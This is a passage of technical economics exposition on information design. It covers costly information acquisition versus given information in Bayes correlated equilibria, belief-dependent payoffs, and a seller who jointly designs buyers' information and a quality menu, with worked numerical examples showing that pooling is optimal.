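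Denti and Ravid give an example in which separation removes much more. Ann and Bob can each put money into project A, project B or the stock market. A and B are equally likely to be the better project. If Ann and Bob choose the same project, each gets 2 when it is the better one and 1 when it is not. Otherwise both get 0. Suppose they both fund the better project half the time and both choose the market the other half. This is obedient, since neither gains by deviating alone. But when Ann hears "market", she knows that Bob is not funding a project, so she gets 0 whatever she does. Funding A is therefore optimal for her both after "market" and after "A", although her beliefs differ, so she has no reason to acquire costly information that distinguishes the two cases. Under separation, either both always choose the market or neither ever does.

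Such cases are rare. If the market's payoff were slightly below 0, choosing it would never be optimal, and obedience alone would rule it out. More generally, Denti and Ravid prove that for almost all payoffs, separated outcomes come arbitrarily close to every Bayes correlated equilibrium. So an analyst usually cannot tell from behaviour whether people were given their information or acquired it at a cost.

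But the difference matters for welfare. The analyst doesn't know the cost of information, so the same behaviour is compatible with a range of net payoffs. A player's net payoff can be anything from what he would get by choosing the best single action without information up to, but not including, his payoff before costs. If the firm learns the state and invests only when conditions are good, it earns 0.275 before costs, but it may have spent all of this on learning the state.

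With the slightly worse market, Ann and Bob each get at least 0.6 in any Bayes correlated equilibrium if their information is free, but may get only 0.5 if they have to buy it. They may get 0.5 when they always coordinate on the worse project, which earns them 1 each before paying for information. Without information, Ann would fund A, match Bob half the time and earn 0.5, so she may have paid up to 0.5 for it, leaving her with 0.5. A government that plans for the worst case may therefore choose a different policy depending on whether people's information is free or bought.

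The option to buy information can also limit what a sender achieves, though Denti and Ravid do not include a sender. Suppose that after the government's recommendation, the firm can pay 0.05 to learn the state before deciding. A firm that hears "invest" then obeys only if it puts probability at least 0.95 on the good state. The government can therefore recommend investment in at most 5.3 per cent of bad cases, and its payoff falls from 0.775 to 0.526, even though the firm never pays for the check. The obedience constraints are still linear, because checking first is one more action that the firm must not prefer to obeying.

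### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

A single receiver may also care about uncertainty itself. Recommendations still suffice if each action is optimal on a convex set of posteriors, a condition given by Murra-Anton and colleagues.

Suppose that the firm subtracts 0.2 times the variance of its payoff from its expected payoff. At posterior μ, investing is then worth

1.55μ − 1 − 0.48μ(1 − μ).

This is negative up to μ = 0.709 and positive above it. Each action is therefore optimal on a single interval and the principle holds. The obedience condition becomes p_B ≤ 0.41 p_G, so the obedient rules form a narrower triangle. The government's best payoff falls to 0.705.

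With more than two states, the convex set of posteriors at which an action is optimal can have a curved boundary. The obedient rules still form a convex set, because the average of any two posteriors in such a set is also in it. But linear programming may not find the best rule exactly, and the sender may need more general convex optimisation.

If the sets are not convex, the sender may need to say more than which action to take. In the earlier example of an action worth ¼ − p(1 − p) and an alternative worth 0.1, the first action is optimal when p is below 0.184 or above 0.816. Two versions of the recommendation are enough, one for each interval.

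### Choosing the rules as well

In all these cases, the sender takes the actions and payoffs as given. In *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026) study a seller who chooses both what buyers learn and what they can buy. The seller has a fixed stock of goods of different qualities. A buyer with value v who gets quality q and pays p has payoff vq − p. Buyers learn about their own values only through the seller, and buying is voluntary.

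The seller ranks buyers by expected value and goods by quality, with r running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If W(r) is the expected value of the buyer at rank r and X(r) is the quality he gets, the highest revenue compatible with voluntary choice is

W(0)X(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − r) W(r) dX(r).

For each small increase in quality, the seller can charge what the buyer at that rank would pay for it, and every higher-ranked buyer pays that price too. This formula already includes the buyers' incentives, much as obedience describes what receivers are willing to do.

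Let V(r) be the buyers' true values by rank. The seller can produce any W that averages V over groups of buyers. Formally, for every z between 0 and 1,

∫_z¹ W(r) dr ≤ ∫_z¹ V(r) dr, with equality at z = 0.

The same inequality limits X in terms of the stock, but the equality need not hold because the seller can leave goods unsold. The seller can therefore choose W and X directly, without listing signals and menus. But revenue depends on the product of W and X, so choosing both together is not a linear programme.

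Bergemann and colleagues prove that pooling is always optimal in this setting. The seller never tells all buyers their exact values, and offers fewer distinct items than she could. Pooling is not always optimal when she chooses only the menu or only the information. If buyers already know their values, the best menu can offer a separate quality to every buyer it serves. If goods must go to buyers in order of expected value, the best information depends on the stock's hazard rate, which is the density of goods at a given quality divided by the share of goods at least that good. If the rate falls with quality, the seller should tell buyers everything, and if it rises, she should tell them nothing.

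Suppose that values and qualities are both uniform between 0 and 1. The seller's revenue per buyer is:

| what the seller chooses | what she does | revenue |
|---|---|---|
| only the menu, with informed buyers | sells the better half of the stock, one quality per buyer | 0.208 |
| only the information, with goods allocated in order of expected value | tells buyers nothing | 0.250 |
| both | tells buyers only whether they are in the top two thirds | 0.296 |

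In the last case, the seller offers a random item from the best two thirds of the stock for 4/9. A buyer in the top group has an expected value of 2/3 and expects quality 2/3, so he is just willing to pay that price. On average, buyers gain nothing, but they would gain 0.083 with full information.

Pooling raises revenue because it reduces buyers' gains by more than it reduces the total value of the sales. Suppose the seller starts from the best menu for informed buyers, then pools the buyers ranked between 0.6 and 0.7 and gives them all the average quality in that range. Some of the better goods now go to buyers who value them less, which lowers the total value of the sales by about 0.00008 per buyer. But buyers can no longer use small differences in value to pay less, so their total gain falls by about 0.0009. If the seller halves the width of the band, the loss in sales value falls to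 an eighth, while the reduction in buyers' gains falls only to about a quarter. When values and qualities vary continuously, a narrow enough band therefore always raises revenue.

The same formulas describe a symmetric auction of one object, where the quality a bidder gets is his probability of winning. If the object always goes to the bidder with the highest expected value, the seller should tell bidders their exact values up to a threshold and pool everyone above it. With many bidders, the pooled group averages about two people regardless of the total. The seller thus gives up a little precision at the top to keep at least two strong bidders competing.

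The result depends on the seller controlling everything that buyers learn about their own values. A buyer who already knows his value can ignore a vaguer report, so the seller cannot pool him with others by withholding information. The result also depends on payoffs being linear in quality and on the seller being able to charge for quality.

An analyst may also not know the rules of the game. Makris and Renou cite the Brexit negotiations, where it was hard to say who could do what and when. Doval and Ely (2020) take only the states, the possible consequences and the payoffs as given, and describe every outcome that could arise under some order of moves and some information. Makris and Renou's approach requires knowing the order of moves, but it allows players' actions to affect how later states arise, which Doval and Ely's does not.
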